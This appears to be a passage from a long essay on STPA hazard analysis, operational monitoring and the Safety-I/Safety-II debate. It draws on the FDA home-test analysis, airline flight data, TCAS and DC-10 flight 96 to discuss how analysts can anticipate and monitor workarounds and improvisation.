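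An analyst can do all of this without writing any unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas recommend a full STPA causal analysis only in some cases, and perhaps only for parts of the organisation. Their example is risk management. Most companies put effort into it, so the reasons it works badly may not be clear. Possible causes include missing information, poor training, a culture that prefers good news, and pressure from above to downgrade the risks of important projects. They add that different control actions within risk management may fail for different reasons. For example, a manager may overlook a type of risk for one reason and neglect contingency plans for another. This is a good reason to list at least some of a manager's actions.

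The chapter treats departing from the plan as both a problem and something to encourage. Its list of the company's problems includes late changes that leave workarounds as the only practical solution, which results in a deficient product. These workarounds are compromises in a design, unlike a nurse's shortcuts. Another listed problem is that "heroism and cowboy engineering" have become standard and managers reward them highly. But the list also says that managers rely too much on rigid processes and that employees are afraid to take risks. One of the resulting requirements is that the company must encourage and reward innovation, flexibility and appropriate risk-taking.

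These positions are compatible if the heroics are mostly a result of poor planning. Leveson and Thomas report hearing in interviews that most engineering innovation goes into rescuing projects, at the expense of better products. But an engineer could skip the same review to rescue a schedule or to try out a promising design, and the requirement relies on the word "appropriate" to distinguish the two cases. The chapter gives no test for what is appropriate. Some of its other requirements are much easier to check. For instance, projects must pass reviews called gates before moving to the next phase, and someone other than the project manager must decide whether they have passed, which an auditor can check by looking at who signed.

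### How much detail to give a regulator

Harrington does list control actions for regulators in an analysis of US over-the-counter diagnostic tests, such as pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. The analysis extends an earlier study by Leveson and colleagues.

Harrington compares choosing the level of detail in a control structure to choosing a map. A driver's map shows street names but not buildings, while a subway map distorts distances to make the lines easier to follow. Neither is the one correct map, and a traveller may need both. People can't understand a control structure that has too much detail, but analysts miss dangerous interactions if it has too little.

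In the main analysis, Harrington treats the FDA as a single controller, although he could have divided it into departments. The whole system, from the federal government down to patients, has seven kinds of controller and 21 control actions. The FDA has four of these control actions: creating regulations, approving tests, issuing corrective actions to manufacturers, and auditing manufacturers.

The earlier study did not include creating regulations or auditing as control actions. Harrington's table has 23 unsafe control actions for the FDA, of which 15 are new. Twelve of those 15 belong to the two added control actions, so most of the improvement in this step came from listing more control actions.

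The longer list also includes a very broad label, "creates regulations", which could cover almost anything a regulator decides. One entry under it is that the FDA creates regulations that are insufficient to manage safety effectively. This has the form of a control action but is hardly more specific than saying that the FDA is responsible for safety. Other entries under the label are more useful, such as regulations that no test can meet, or that take more work to administer than the FDA has resources for.

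How to classify an audit is a smaller choice that affects the table. Harrington uses an audit as an example of an action with no duration, and incomplete audits are supposed to come up later in the analysis. But in the third step of the home test analysis, Harrington's column for actions that the controller gives already includes an audit that is insufficient to identify a company's faulty processes.

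This does no harm, since the analysis includes the poor audit either way. But a real audit takes time, and the auditors could leave before seeing the second production line. If the analyst treats the audit as continuous, filling in the last column means considering what happens when it ends too soon. With the broader entry, the analyst has to think of early departure without a prompt, as one of many ways an audit could be insufficient.

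### A late corrective action

Harrington's thesis contributes mainly to the fourth step, where it extends France's work on operators to managers and organisations. It adapts a general model of a controller to fit people better, for instance by replacing a machine's modes with a person's goals. A clinician who wants to cut costs may choose a different treatment from one who wants to keep on good terms with a drug company, even if the patient tells them both the same thing.

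Harrington wrote 113 scenario prompts based on this model and on research into memory, attention, bias and decision-making. Each prompt is a sentence with blanks for the controller, the action and the information involved. In one, the controller ignores some feedback because incentives have made a different measure seem more important. The analyst fills in the blanks, then considers whether the resulting scenario is plausible in the real system.

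Harrington tried the prompts on one unsafe control action (3.4), in which the FDA issues a corrective action too late after a test has given a series of inappropriate results. The table shows the number of prompts of each kind and how many Harrington developed into full scenarios.

| What goes wrong | Prompts | Full scenarios for UCA 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The controller has correct information but acts unsafely | 46 | 3 |
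| The controller's information is missing or misleading | 33 | 7 |
| The controller decides safely, but the action does not arrive as intended | 17 | 1 |
| The action arrives, but the recipient does not respond properly | 17 | 0 |
| **Total** | **113** | **11** |

The original study had found six scenarios for the same unsafe control action, so the total rose to 17. All six of the originals concern information that the FDA lacks or gets too late:

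- Patients don't know where to report a problem.
- Few data come in once a test is on sale.
- The data that do come in are not standardised.
- Filters meant to block false reports from rival companies also remove real ones.
- Trends take months to emerge.
- Usability studies missed some of the ways people misuse the test.

Eight of the eleven new scenarios are also about information. For example, doctors who discover a wrong result have no duty to report it, and manufacturers may withhold data because they don't trust the FDA. Some of these overlap with the original six.

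In one of the other three, the FDA concentrates on approving new tests because the federal government has told it to be less punitive. In another, the government instructs the FDA not to act. In the third, the Department of Justice has to approve the corrective action and rejects the first proposal. Better reporting from patients would not solve any of these problems.

Some prompts deal directly with open-ended behaviour. One has the analyst consider whether workarounds have changed how people do a task without the controller knowing. Harrington used it to derive a scenario in which patients who test themselves often start skipping steps, with no indication that this affects the result. In another scenario, patients publicise "hacks" to get the result they want. The FDA's table would not have included either scenario, because both involve things patients do.

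Another prompt Harrington lists for the FDA is that the controller may have had too little time or mental energy to invent a new solution when no existing one was safe. The cause of the harm would then be a failure to improvise. Harrington does not develop this prompt into a scenario.

The comparison with the original study is weak evidence for the prompts, and the thesis says it was not a rigorous validation. Harrington already had the first set of results, consulted experts and did further research, so some of the gain may come from analysing the system a second time, as with Thornberry's re-analysis. The thesis proposes a fairer test, in which two similar groups analyse the same system and only one uses the prompts.

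Harrington gives other limitations. The prompts overlap, so they can produce the same scenario twice. They help analysts find scenarios but not unsafe control actions, which analysts without training in human factors may also struggle to identify. The number of prompts could easily become overwhelming, because there is no way yet to filter out those that don't apply. For the FDA's 23 unsafe control actions alone, an analyst would have to consider 2,599 prompts.

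Every prompt also starts from an unsafe control action already in the table. If an FDA official skips the formal corrective action and privately asks a manufacturer to withdraw a bad batch, no prompt leads the analyst to consider whether that request is itself dangerous, for example because patients who already have the faulty tests at home never hear about the withdrawal.

### A project manager's responsibility for risk

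In the company Leveson and Thomas describe, the project manager is responsible for risk management. One of the company's problems is that some projects leave risk analysis to inexperienced engineers. Another is that some measures against known risks have no funding or place in the master schedule. The chapter does not derive unsafe control actions from this responsibility, so the wording below only illustrates how an analyst might do it.

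Written as a responsibility, it could read "The project manager must ensure that the project identifies its serious risks and deals with them." This covers all of those problems and many others that nobody would think to list. For example, the manager would clearly breach it by persuading an engineer to change a rating from "high" to "medium", or by holding the risk review on a day when the only expert is away.

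However, an auditor who visits halfway through the project will find it hard to tell whether the manager is complying, because people can reasonably disagree about which risks are serious and what counts as dealing with them. The answer may become clear only after something has gone wrong, when almost any manager will appear to have failed, which is awkward for STPA because it tries to avoid blaming individuals.

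The alternative is to list control actions and derive constraints from their misuse.

| Control action | When it is unsafe | Constraint an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Assign someone to assess risks | The manager assigns an engineer who has never worked with the technology | The assessor must have worked on an earlier project with the same technology |
| Fund a measure against a risk | The manager does not fund it when the assessor has rated the risk high | Every measure against a high risk must have a budget before the next gate |
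| Schedule the measure | The manager schedules it too late to change the design | The master schedule must place the measure before the design is final |

An auditor could check all three constraints from the project's records. Leveson and Thomas come close to this when they require that measures against risks have funding and a place in the master schedule. In another requirement, they ask only that risk management be "properly resourced", which an auditor would again find hard to check.

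But the manager who gets a rating changed to "medium" passes all three tests, because a medium risk doesn't need a budget. The constraints give the manager a new reason to change the rating, since a high rating now costs money. Harrington describes a similar effect in hospitals, where managers might require clinicians to acknowledge every laboratory result within an hour. Clinicians who want to avoid a reprimand may get into the habit of acknowledging results before they have properly looked at them.

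The analyst could add "change a risk rating" to the list, but the manager could then discourage engineers from recording the risk at all. A constraint on the record may be better, such as requiring a signature from outside the project before anyone lowers a rating. This would work no matter how the manager persuaded the engineer, as long as the engineer had already recorded the original rating.

Analysts still need the broad responsibility for risks that nobody records. If an auditor finds the paperwork in order but learns that the team has been ignoring a serious risk, the manager has failed in that responsibility, and the analysts know that their list of actions has a gap. But the auditor has to hear about the risk from someone other than the manager. Leveson and Thomas's requirement that engineers have independent ways to raise technical risks would help.

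## Monitoring flight operations for behaviour the analysis did not foresee

Airline analysts can keep the list of control actions short, watch real flights for behaviour that doesn't fit the analysis, and then correct the analysis. They can do this because aircraft record much of what crews do on every flight. Finding gaps this way depends less on luck than waiting for an auditor to hear about a risk that nobody recorded.

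### Comparing flights with the analysis

Airlines already practise flight data monitoring, which Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite define as recording and analysing data from an aircraft's quick access recorder. The MIT thesis *Monitoring safety during airline operations* (2017) says that airlines can now monitor more than 1,000 parameters per flight but have limited resources to analyse them. One way to cope is to look for exceedances, where a value goes outside a set limit. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a programme in which analysts flagged an approach if the aircraft flew too far above or below its proper descent path, or if the ground-proximity system warned the crew to pull up.

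Silva Castilho (2019), in *Active STPA*, an MIT dissertation that Leveson supervised, objects that most indicators in aviation are reactive because they measure only exceedances. A crew could skip the same check on every landing and stay within every limit. Active STPA therefore adds a comparison with the hazard analysis:

1. The airline collects flight data events and voluntary reports from its staff.
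2. Analysts compare these events with the existing STPA.
3. Where the two differ, the analysts reconsider what they had assumed about human behaviour and the operating environment.
4. They identify new defences, which the airline puts in place.
5. They keep the results, so that knowledge of how the system behaves builds up over time.

According to *Future IASMS Perspective for Commercial Air Carriers* (2022), the FAA's safety management framework already included checking that an airline's existing controls work and watching for hazards that need new ones. Active STPA gives the people doing this detailed predictions to compare with events.

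The Moscow landing can illustrate this comparison. Suppose an airline finds in its data that some crews move the reverser lever straight to maximum without stopping to check that the reversers are in position. The reversers deploy every time, so nothing bad happens. The right next step for the analysts depends on how much of this their STPA already includes.

- It may contain both the unsafe control action and a scenario that explains it, such as a crew hurrying on a short runway. The analysts foresaw the behaviour, but the defence against it, a line in the flight manual, isn't working. The airline needs a stronger one.
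- It may contain the unsafe control action but no scenario that fits. The analysts then have to find out why crews do this. Perhaps pilots can't feel the intermediate stop on the lever. The analysts add that scenario and look for a defence that suits it.
- If the only listed action is "slow the aircraft", nothing in the table mentions the lever. The analysts can add "command reverse thrust" and go through the four columns for it.

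When analysts add an action like this, the flight data have corrected the list itself, which STPA's third step cannot do.

An event that matches an entry in the table is also a sign of a problem. Leveson and Thomas say that if something hazardous happens after engineers thought they had prevented it, there was a flaw in the engineering process or in its assumptions about the people involved. They want the company to correct that flaw as well as the immediate problem.

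Silva Castilho's abstract describes the process but doesn't give the number of discrepancies or new defences, so it doesn't show how often real flights contradict an STPA. *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis* (Kusumoto and Lahoz, 2024) applies the same idea outside flight operations, to protecting the data of aerospace research organisations.

### Migration towards higher risk

Active STPA looks for leading indicators, which are signs of rising risk that appear before an accident. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, argues that such signs should exist because most major accidents happen after an organisation has moved towards higher risk, relaxing its safeguards as safety competes with other goals. This takes time, so somebody could notice it and intervene.

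Leveson's main illustration is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant was losing money, and the company ordered cuts. Staff turned off the refrigeration unit that kept the toxic chemical cool and raised the alarm's temperature threshold to match. Maintenance declined, and critical jobs went unfilled when someone called in sick. Two years before the leak, an audit had found that many of the safety devices were inadequate or didn't work, but Union Carbide did not make sure anyone fixed them.

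Leveson says that nearly every major accident shows a similar migration in hindsight. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators study organisations that have had accidents. Many other organisations may cut maintenance and ignore audits for years without a disaster. If so, these signs would produce many false alarms. Leveson is also sceptical of the general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, that industry has spent decades trying to develop. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. NASA was gathering 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none helped predict the loss.

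Leveson's alternative is to monitor the assumptions on which the safety of a particular system depends. They are of three kinds:

- The models and assumptions behind the original design were correct.
- People build, operate and maintain the system as its designers assumed.
- Later changes in the system or its surroundings do not make the original assumptions false.

The changes Leveson means include workarounds and unauthorised changes in procedure. Monitoring can therefore detect a workaround that no analyst imagined, if it breaks an assumption somebody wrote down.

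Analysts decide which assumptions need attention by asking whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. They don't estimate the probability of failure, which Leveson considers impossible to do for people who change their behaviour. For example, analysts can ignore the assumption that no meteorite will hit the aircraft, but they need to pay attention to the assumption that pilots will keep using a switch as its designers intended.

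### A switch in the collision avoidance system

Leveson's example of such a switch is in TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. Because such an instruction could distract a pilot during takeoff, the designers provided a mode that displays the traffic but gives no instructions. They assumed that pilots would use it only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft are supposed to fly close together.

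The mode removes one hazard but creates another, because a crew who leave it on will get no instruction when they need one. To turn the assumption into a leading indicator, the analysts have to document the four things in the table below. The assumption and the idea of using flight data to check how pilots behave are Leveson's. The other details are illustrative.

| What the analysts document | Entry for the traffic-only mode |
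|---|---|
| The assumption | Pilots select the mode only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways |
| How to check it | Compare the position of the switch with the phase of flight in the recorded data |
| When to check it | Every month, and whenever air traffic procedures change |
| What to do if it is false | Ask crews why, then change the checklist or add an alert for a switch left in this mode |

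Leveson uses the term "signpost" for an event, such as a change in air traffic procedures, that analysts have decided in advance should prompt a check. Signposts keep the checking manageable because many assumptions can fail only after a particular change.

Because the assumption includes the word "only", any use of the mode outside the two permitted situations counts as a warning, so the analysts don't have to think of every occasion on which a pilot might misuse it. But the assumption concerns just one switch. A pilot could also disable TCAS by turning it off, and Leveson notes that running its self-test in flight stops it working for up to 20 seconds.

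An airline could cover all of these by checking a condition of the aircraft instead, for example that TCAS can give instructions throughout the cruise. Like the required signature on a lowered risk rating, that check would also catch methods nobody had thought of, though it would not explain why the crew had used them.

Sometimes the best sign of a workaround is the pressure that leads to it. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an independent technical authority to approve exceptions to safety requirements. If approvals took too long, engineers might start working around the process. Leveson therefore proposes tracking approval times and, if they begin to lengthen, finding out why and shortening them. NASA could measure these times from its own records, whereas engineers might have had good reason not to report a workaround.

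### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring first requires that departures from procedure leave a trace. Flight data can show where a lever was, but not whether the pilot looked at the display before moving it or whether the second pilot's spoken confirmation was more than habit. Hospital override records had the same weakness. Airlines partly make up for this with observers. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes audits in which an observer sits in the cockpit on normal flights. Crews may follow procedures more closely, however, when they know they are being watched.

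An airline also has to examine the records it has, which the airline in the Moscow accident failed to do. The captain's habitual mishandling of reverse thrust was a nearly ideal case for monitoring, because it had happened repeatedly without disaster before it contributed to the accident.

Many departures from expected behaviour come with less warning than that. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a crew encountered the same fault and landed safely, which left one day to learn from their flight. An airline could not have found a trend in how its pilots handled the fault either, because hardly any had encountered it. Migration reasonably describes habits that people form over hundreds of ordinary flights, but it fits rare emergencies poorly and may not fit an AI agent whose behaviour changes overnight with a new model.

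Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, air traffic control told one crew to descend while TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, told them to climb. They followed the controller. Leveson identifies three assumptions that had failed: that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey TCAS when it conflicted with the controller, and that the airline was training them to do so.

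The staffing assumption had been false at night for some time, and the training assumption for a long time. Checking a roster and a training syllabus would have shown this, with no need to wait for two aircraft to converge. Nobody had checked whether pilots were obeying TCAS in such conflicts, and even a diligent airline might have had few cases to examine. It makes more sense to monitor the conditions that produce such behaviour.

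The early departures also have to be survivable, because if an action is catastrophic the first time anyone takes it, monitoring can only help later crews. Leveson and Thomas say that a company should review its whole safety engineering process if a hazard occurs, even without an accident, but that a check at that stage will probably come too late to prevent a loss. They use STPA's loss scenarios to find assumptions that would fail sooner.

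Staff reports can reveal what recorders don't measure, including acts that nobody listed in the analysis and the reasons for them. The National Academies notes that airlines must have a voluntary, non-punitive reporting system. But Leveson expects limited results from a programme that relies mainly on adverse events, partly because people often don't report their errors.

An airline can treat willingness to report as another assumption to monitor. Braganza and Hirsch (2025), in *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline*, do this at Sunwing. For one of their four indicators, they use the reporting rate and an employee survey to check the assumption that employees are willing and able to raise safety concerns. The survey is useful because a falling reporting rate could mean either that crews have fewer problems or that they have stopped mentioning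 them.

### Choosing what to look for and acting on it

Flight recorders capture more than 1,000 parameters per flight, so an airline has to choose what to examine. *Monitoring safety during airline operations* proposes using STPA and its assumptions to make that choice. This is sensible, but analysts who search the data for violations of assumptions they have written down will tend to miss behaviour they never considered, even when it was recorded. Active STPA is less prone to this problem because analysts also start from events and reports, then check whether the analysis covers them.

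Analysts still have to interpret each discrepancy they find. Some unforeseen behaviour makes a flight safer, so adding a defence against every discrepancy could prevent useful actions. New defences also depend on their own assumptions, as the traffic-only mode did.

Managers may ignore a warning that an assumption no longer holds. Leveson describes a chemical company whose engineers had judged in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The engineers who designed the next plant still assumed that the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident. Leveson says people sometimes fail to act on warnings because of "defensive avoidance", the tendency to explain away information that is stressful or conflicts with other goals. She recommends agreeing on the response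 before the assumption fails, and perhaps giving the monitoring to people who are not responsible for the schedule.

There is still little evidence that such programmes work. Leveson reports a trial of EWaSAP, a related method that adds early warning signs to STPA, at a drinking water treatment plant. The trial produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and staff and managers considered 14 important enough to adopt. But EWaSAP concentrates on physical signs, so the trial does not show much about whether such programmes can catch unexpected behaviour.

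At Sunwing, the indicators are now a standing item at Safety Review Board meetings, and Braganza and Hirsch say the indicators have influenced the airline's safety objectives. Some are crude. For example, the airline uses executives' years in the industry, time in each role and level of education to judge whether they have enough expertise to make good safety decisions. Braganza and Hirsch do not report any effect on accidents, and a single airline has too few accidents for a before-and-after comparison to mean much.

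## Whether improvisation is a hazard or a resource

When flight data show crews doing something the analysts never listed, the airline has to decide whether to prevent it or teach it to other crews. STPA students learn about one case where teaching it looks like the better choice.

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10, flight 96, had just left Detroit with 67 people on board when its rear cargo door blew out. Thomas (2015) reports in a set of teaching slides, *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, that part of the cabin floor collapsed and severed all the control cables and hydraulics. But the captain, Bryce McCormick, had earlier decided to practise flying with only the engines, and he landed the plane without any deaths.

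The slide overstates the damage. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), all three hydraulic systems stayed intact. The falling floor jammed the rudder, made the elevators (which raise and lower the nose) very hard to move, and cut the tail engine's controls. The ailerons, which bank the aircraft, and both wing engines still worked.

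### Flying and steering with the engines

McCormick held the ailerons to the left to counter a constant pull to the right, and used the wing engines to help keep the nose up. When the crew lowered the landing gear and flaps, the rate of descent rose from about 800 to 1,500 feet per minute. Extra thrust brought it back to 800, but the aircraft then had to land unusually fast.

After touchdown the aircraft veered right, and McCormick put both wing engines into reverse. The first officer then took the right engine out of reverse and gave the left one full reverse thrust. The drag on the left side kept the aircraft running parallel to the runway until it began to turn back. Eleven people had minor injuries.

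According to Air & Space Magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*, the older airliners McCormick had flown let pilots move the control surfaces by hand if the hydraulics failed, but the DC-10 did not. So he spent hours in a simulator finding out what a crew could do without hydraulics, and learned to turn the aircraft and raise or lower its nose using the engines.

According to the magazine, McCormick also used unequal thrust to turn back towards Detroit. The NTSB mentions only the ailerons for steering in the air, although in its cockpit transcript the first officer suggests, four minutes after the blowout, that they could probably steer with the engines. The NTSB describes steering by thrust only on the runway, where the first officer did it, not the captain who had practised it.

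The accident itself began with an improvisation. In Detroit, a ramp agent could not close the cargo door's handle with normal force and pushed it shut with a knee. This left a small vent door slightly crooked. The agent pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The latches had not fully closed, but the cockpit warning light stayed off, probably because the force on the handle had bent the mechanism enough to trip the light's switch.

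### How analysts would record these acts

Any list of an airline crew's control actions would include setting thrust and applying reverse thrust. Both mainly control speed, and an analyst would normally assign steering to the rudder, ailerons and nosewheel. A crew that steers with the engines is therefore using a listed action for a purpose the list doesn't include. The entries below are illustrative.

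| What someone did | Control action | Unsafe control action an analyst could write |
|---|---|---|
| The ramp agent forced the handle shut | Lock the cargo door | The agent stows the handle when the latches have not closed |
| The captain added power during the descent | Set thrust | The crew do not add thrust when the aircraft is sinking too fast and the elevators are too heavy to correct it |
| The first officer reversed only the left engine | Apply reverse thrust | The crew apply unequal reverse thrust when the aircraft is rolling straight |
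| | | The crew do not apply unequal reverse thrust when the aircraft is leaving the runway and the rudder has jammed |

An analyst would probably think of the third entry first, because unequal reverse thrust can swing a healthy aircraft off the runway. The fourth entry treats the same manoeuvre as necessary when the crew has lost the rudder. Inverting this entry gives a requirement that crews steer with reverse thrust in that situation, which the airline could then teach. But to write the entry, an analyst would have to know that the manoeuvre works. As with the nurses' barcode workarounds, this is easy once somebody has described what the operators did.

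If the analyst thinks only of the third entry, its wording matters a lot. With the context included, the constraint is that crews must not apply unequal reverse thrust when the aircraft is rolling straight, and the first officer did not break it. If the analyst leaves the context out, reverse thrust must always be equal. A designer could enforce that rule by linking the two levers, and the first officer could not then have steered with them. Because STPA requires analysts to state the context, it can protect a useful improvisation that nobody has thought of.

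In the fourth step, the analyst would ask why a rudder command might not take effect. A severed cable is an obvious answer, and it leads to recommendations about the floor and cable routing. Neither the successful landing nor a crew rightly disobeying an instruction would appear as a loss scenario, because neither involves a loss.

### Hollnagel's case for Safety-II

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues in his 2014 book, *Safety-I and Safety-II*, that safety specialists pay too little attention to what people do when nothing goes wrong. Leveson quotes the book and tries to rebut it in *Safety-III*, a paper about healthcare.

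Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the view that safety means as few things as possible go wrong. Managers who hold this view see people mainly as a liability and try to prevent variation in how they work. In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and people are a resource that makes the system flexible. On this view, variation in their work is inevitable and often useful, so managers should monitor it instead of trying to eliminate it.

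The argument depends on the claim that things happen "in the same way, regardless of the outcome". People adjust their work to suit the conditions, and the same kind of adjustment can end well or badly. Hollnagel concludes that an organisation can't prevent failures by constraining variation, because doing so would also prevent some of the good results. Investigators should therefore first work out how a job normally goes well, then look at how variations in it could lead to a loss of control.

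Flight 96 gives this some support. The ramp agent and the first officer each found that the usual action was not working and tried something else with the same equipment, without knowing for certain how it would turn out. We can easily call one an error and the other good airmanship only because we know what happened next.

Leveson had already accepted much of this in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), writing that "human error in one situation is human ingenuity in another" and that a designer who eliminated every planning error would also eliminate the need for a human controller. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether engineers already knew that improvisation is valuable, and what they should do about it.

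### Leveson's objections

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls Hollnagel's Safety-II "a giant step backward" and his Safety-I a straw man. In forty years of safety engineering, Leveson has not seen an industry that works the way Hollnagel describes. Engineers keep people in systems because people can deal with events nobody planned for. The healthcare paper gives the example of military aircraft so unstable that only a computer can adjust their control surfaces fast enough. These aircraft still have pilots, who make the higher-level decisions.

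Leveson complains that Hollnagel cites almost no engineering literature. Leveson's reply also has a narrow basis, since it relies heavily on her own career, though that career is long and includes work on several major accident investigations. They may disagree partly because they are looking at different workplaces. Leveson says that much of Hollnagel's book describes workplace safety, and that this has little in common with the safety of aircraft and other engineered systems.

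Hollnagel claims that engineers describe people's successes and failures in the same way as those of equipment, and Leveson asks for examples. The STPA Handbook, which Leveson co-wrote with Thomas, says that STPA handles humans in the same way as other components. This makes Hollnagel's claim less absurd than Leveson suggests, though it doesn't mean that she and Thomas think people are machines. They give human decision-making its own model in an appendix.

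The objection to the phrase "go right" is more damaging. Leveson points out that a chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, while polluting its surroundings. Flight 96 shows the same ambiguity. The agent solved a problem with a stiff handle, and the aircraft left the ramp at 19:11. An airline that counted departures as things going right would have counted this one, even though the door blew out about 14 minutes later.

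Leveson also argues that people learn much less from success than from failure. If workers skip a step and nothing bad happens, they may conclude that the step was unnecessary. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators used it led to a massive overdose of a patient. By that reasoning, a ramp agent who had often forced stiff handles without trouble would have wrongly learned that forcing them was safe.

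However, one of Leveson's own examples supports Hollnagel's view. A nurse did not give a patient a certain drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given that drug in similar cases, and the omission had never mattered. But this was a new type of operation that required the drug, and nobody had told the nurse. The usual handover with the doctor didn't cover the drug, and the electronic record didn't show who should give it.

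Hollnagel says that things happen in the same way regardless of the outcome. Leveson finds it hard to see what he could mean, but this case seems to be an example. The nurse did the same thing as before, and the result was different because the operation had changed. A study of successful operations might have shown that the handover relied on everyone already knowing which drugs to give. It would not have shown that the new operation needed another drug, which someone could find out only by asking what could go wrong.

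Leveson and Hollnagel disagree most clearly over constraints. Leveson thinks restricting variation is sometimes right even if it occasionally prevents something useful. For example, pilots lock the cockpit door to keep attackers out. In the Germanwings crash, a co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, but Leveson judges that attackers are the more likely problem.

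After flight 96, the NTSB recommended that the manufacturer add a constraint of this kind, making it physically impossible to move the handle to its locked position unless the pins that hold the latches were in place. This would have caused a delay, but it would have prevented the ramp agent's improvisation without limiting the pilots. Hollnagel's warning that constraints also remove good results is therefore too general, because what is lost depends on which variation the designer removes.

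The investigators also recommended vents to relieve the pressure on the cabin floor. Air & Space Magazine reports that the FAA agreed not to issue a compulsory order and quietly told the manufacturer to fix the problem. Less than two years later another DC-10, Turkish Airlines flight 981, had a similar blowout, and all 346 people on board died. Teaching every DC-10 crew to control the plane with the engines might have been worthwhile, but it could not have replaced fixing the door's lock.

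### The cargo door in FRAM and in STPA

Hollnagel also developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to analyse variable work. Analysts start with how people normally do a job, divide it into functions (the things that somebody or something has to do), and describe each function by up to six aspects. The right-hand column below illustrates these with the cargo door.

| Aspect | What it means | Lock the cargo door |
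|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function | The last cargo is on board |
| Output | What the function produces | A locked door |
| Precondition | What must be true beforehand | The motor has fully closed the latches |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses | A ramp agent and enough force to move the handle |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The closing procedure |
| Time | When it must happen | Before the scheduled departure |

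The output of one function can be an input, a precondition or any other aspect of another, so the functions form a network. Here, closed latches are the output of the motor and a precondition for locking the door. The analysts ask how each output might vary, for example by being late or imprecise, and whether the functions that depend on it would reduce or worsen the effect. Hollnagel calls it "functional resonance" when several ordinary variations combine to produce an unexpectedly large effect.

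Flight 96 fits this description well. Investigators found the latches less than a fifth of an inch from fully closed, which the NTSB attributed to low voltage at their motor. The agent forced a stiff handle, applying about 120 pounds according to later tests, and the mechanic accepted a crooked vent door. Any one of these might have been harmless. If the agent had not forced the handle, for instance, the partly closed latches would only have delayed the flight.

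An STPA analyst could start with the control actions "close the latches", "stow the handle" and "release the aircraft". Going through the four columns for "stow the handle" would produce the entry about stowing it when the latches have not closed. The analyst could have written the matching constraint without knowing that anyone would use a knee, and it is almost exactly what the investigators recommended after the accident.

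A FRAM analyst would be more likely to find out about agents using a knee to force the handle. Someone who watched ramp agents at work, or asked them what they did about stiff handles, might have learned whether force was the usual remedy. If so, that would be a good reason to test what force does to the mechanism. In STPA, analysts would normally find this in the fourth step, when they ask why an agent might stow the handle too soon. How much they find depends on whether they talk to the ramp agents, as it did with the hospital team that included six nurses.

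Knowing how the accident happened makes both analyses look easy, so the example can't show which method would have found more in 1972. It suggests that FRAM is a useful source of entries for an STPA list, because FRAM analysts write down what people do before deciding which parts are dangerous. Leveson is much less favourable to FRAM and discusses it under linear chain-of-events models, along with the domino and Swiss cheese models. But Hollnagel intended FRAM as an alternative to such models, and its functions can affect one another in loops, which doesn't look much like a chain.

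### Designing for improvisation

Hollnagel says that people can notice when something is going wrong and intervene before it gets serious. Leveson replies that they can do so only if the design lets them, and gives three conditions based on the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. People must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information about the state of the system in time to use it, and change that state. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed.

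Flight 96 met these conditions only in part. The crew knew at once that something was badly wrong, and they still had two engines and the ailerons. But they believed they had lost the stabiliser trim, which adjusts the tail to hold the nose at a chosen angle. The trim switches on the pilots' control wheels worked normally when NTSB investigators tested them. But the position indicator, the manual trim handles and a second set of switches had stopped working, and the crew did not realise they could still use the trim. They landed without it, and both pilots had to pull back on the controls to raise the nose. More skill might not have helped, because little in the cockpit showed that the trim still worked.

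In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson therefore advises designers to allow latitude in how people do a task, so that operators have alternatives when a failure blocks the usual way. She says that operators have avoided many accidents by rigging up devices or improvising procedures.

Latitude alone could be dangerous, so other parts of the advice concern what happens when an improvisation fails. Rasmussen described human error as an unsuccessful experiment in an "unkind environment", one in which people can't correct the effects in time. Leveson therefore recommends that designers:

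- split critical actions into steps, with feedback after each one, as in the sequence "arm, aim, fire"
- make errors visible, and reversible before they do serious harm
- give operators safe ways to test their ideas about what is wrong.

McCormick's simulator was a kind environment in this sense, because a failed attempt to turn the aircraft with its engines did no harm. The ramp agent also got some feedback, a crooked vent door, and reported it. But the crew got no sign of the problem from the warning light, and nobody could reverse the error once the door had blown out.

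Leveson also warns designers not to block errors in a way that stops people from intervening in an emergency. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, and its software did not recognise that it was on the ground. A feature meant to stop the reverse thrusters from deploying in flight kept the pilots from braking until it was too late to avoid an embankment at the end of the runway. Leveson says the designers added the feature because of an earlier accident.

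Most of this advice rests on accident histories and research into how people solve problems, and Leveson does not report a trial comparing designers who followed it with designers who did not. The advice is also only loosely connected to the table of unsafe control actions. A designer who follows it may give pilots separate thrust levers partly so that they have another way to steer, but a later designer could remove that option without contradicting the analysis, just as they could remove an override that nobody foresaw.

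One remedy would be to record the capability as a design constraint, such as "The crew must be able to set the thrust of each engine separately after losing the rudder." Analysts could find such constraints by asking, for each hazard, what the operator could still do if the usual control stopped working. They would need to preserve the means to improvise, but would not have to predict the improvisation itself. Leveson acknowledges that this has limits, because no designer can give people unlimited information or the means to control everything.

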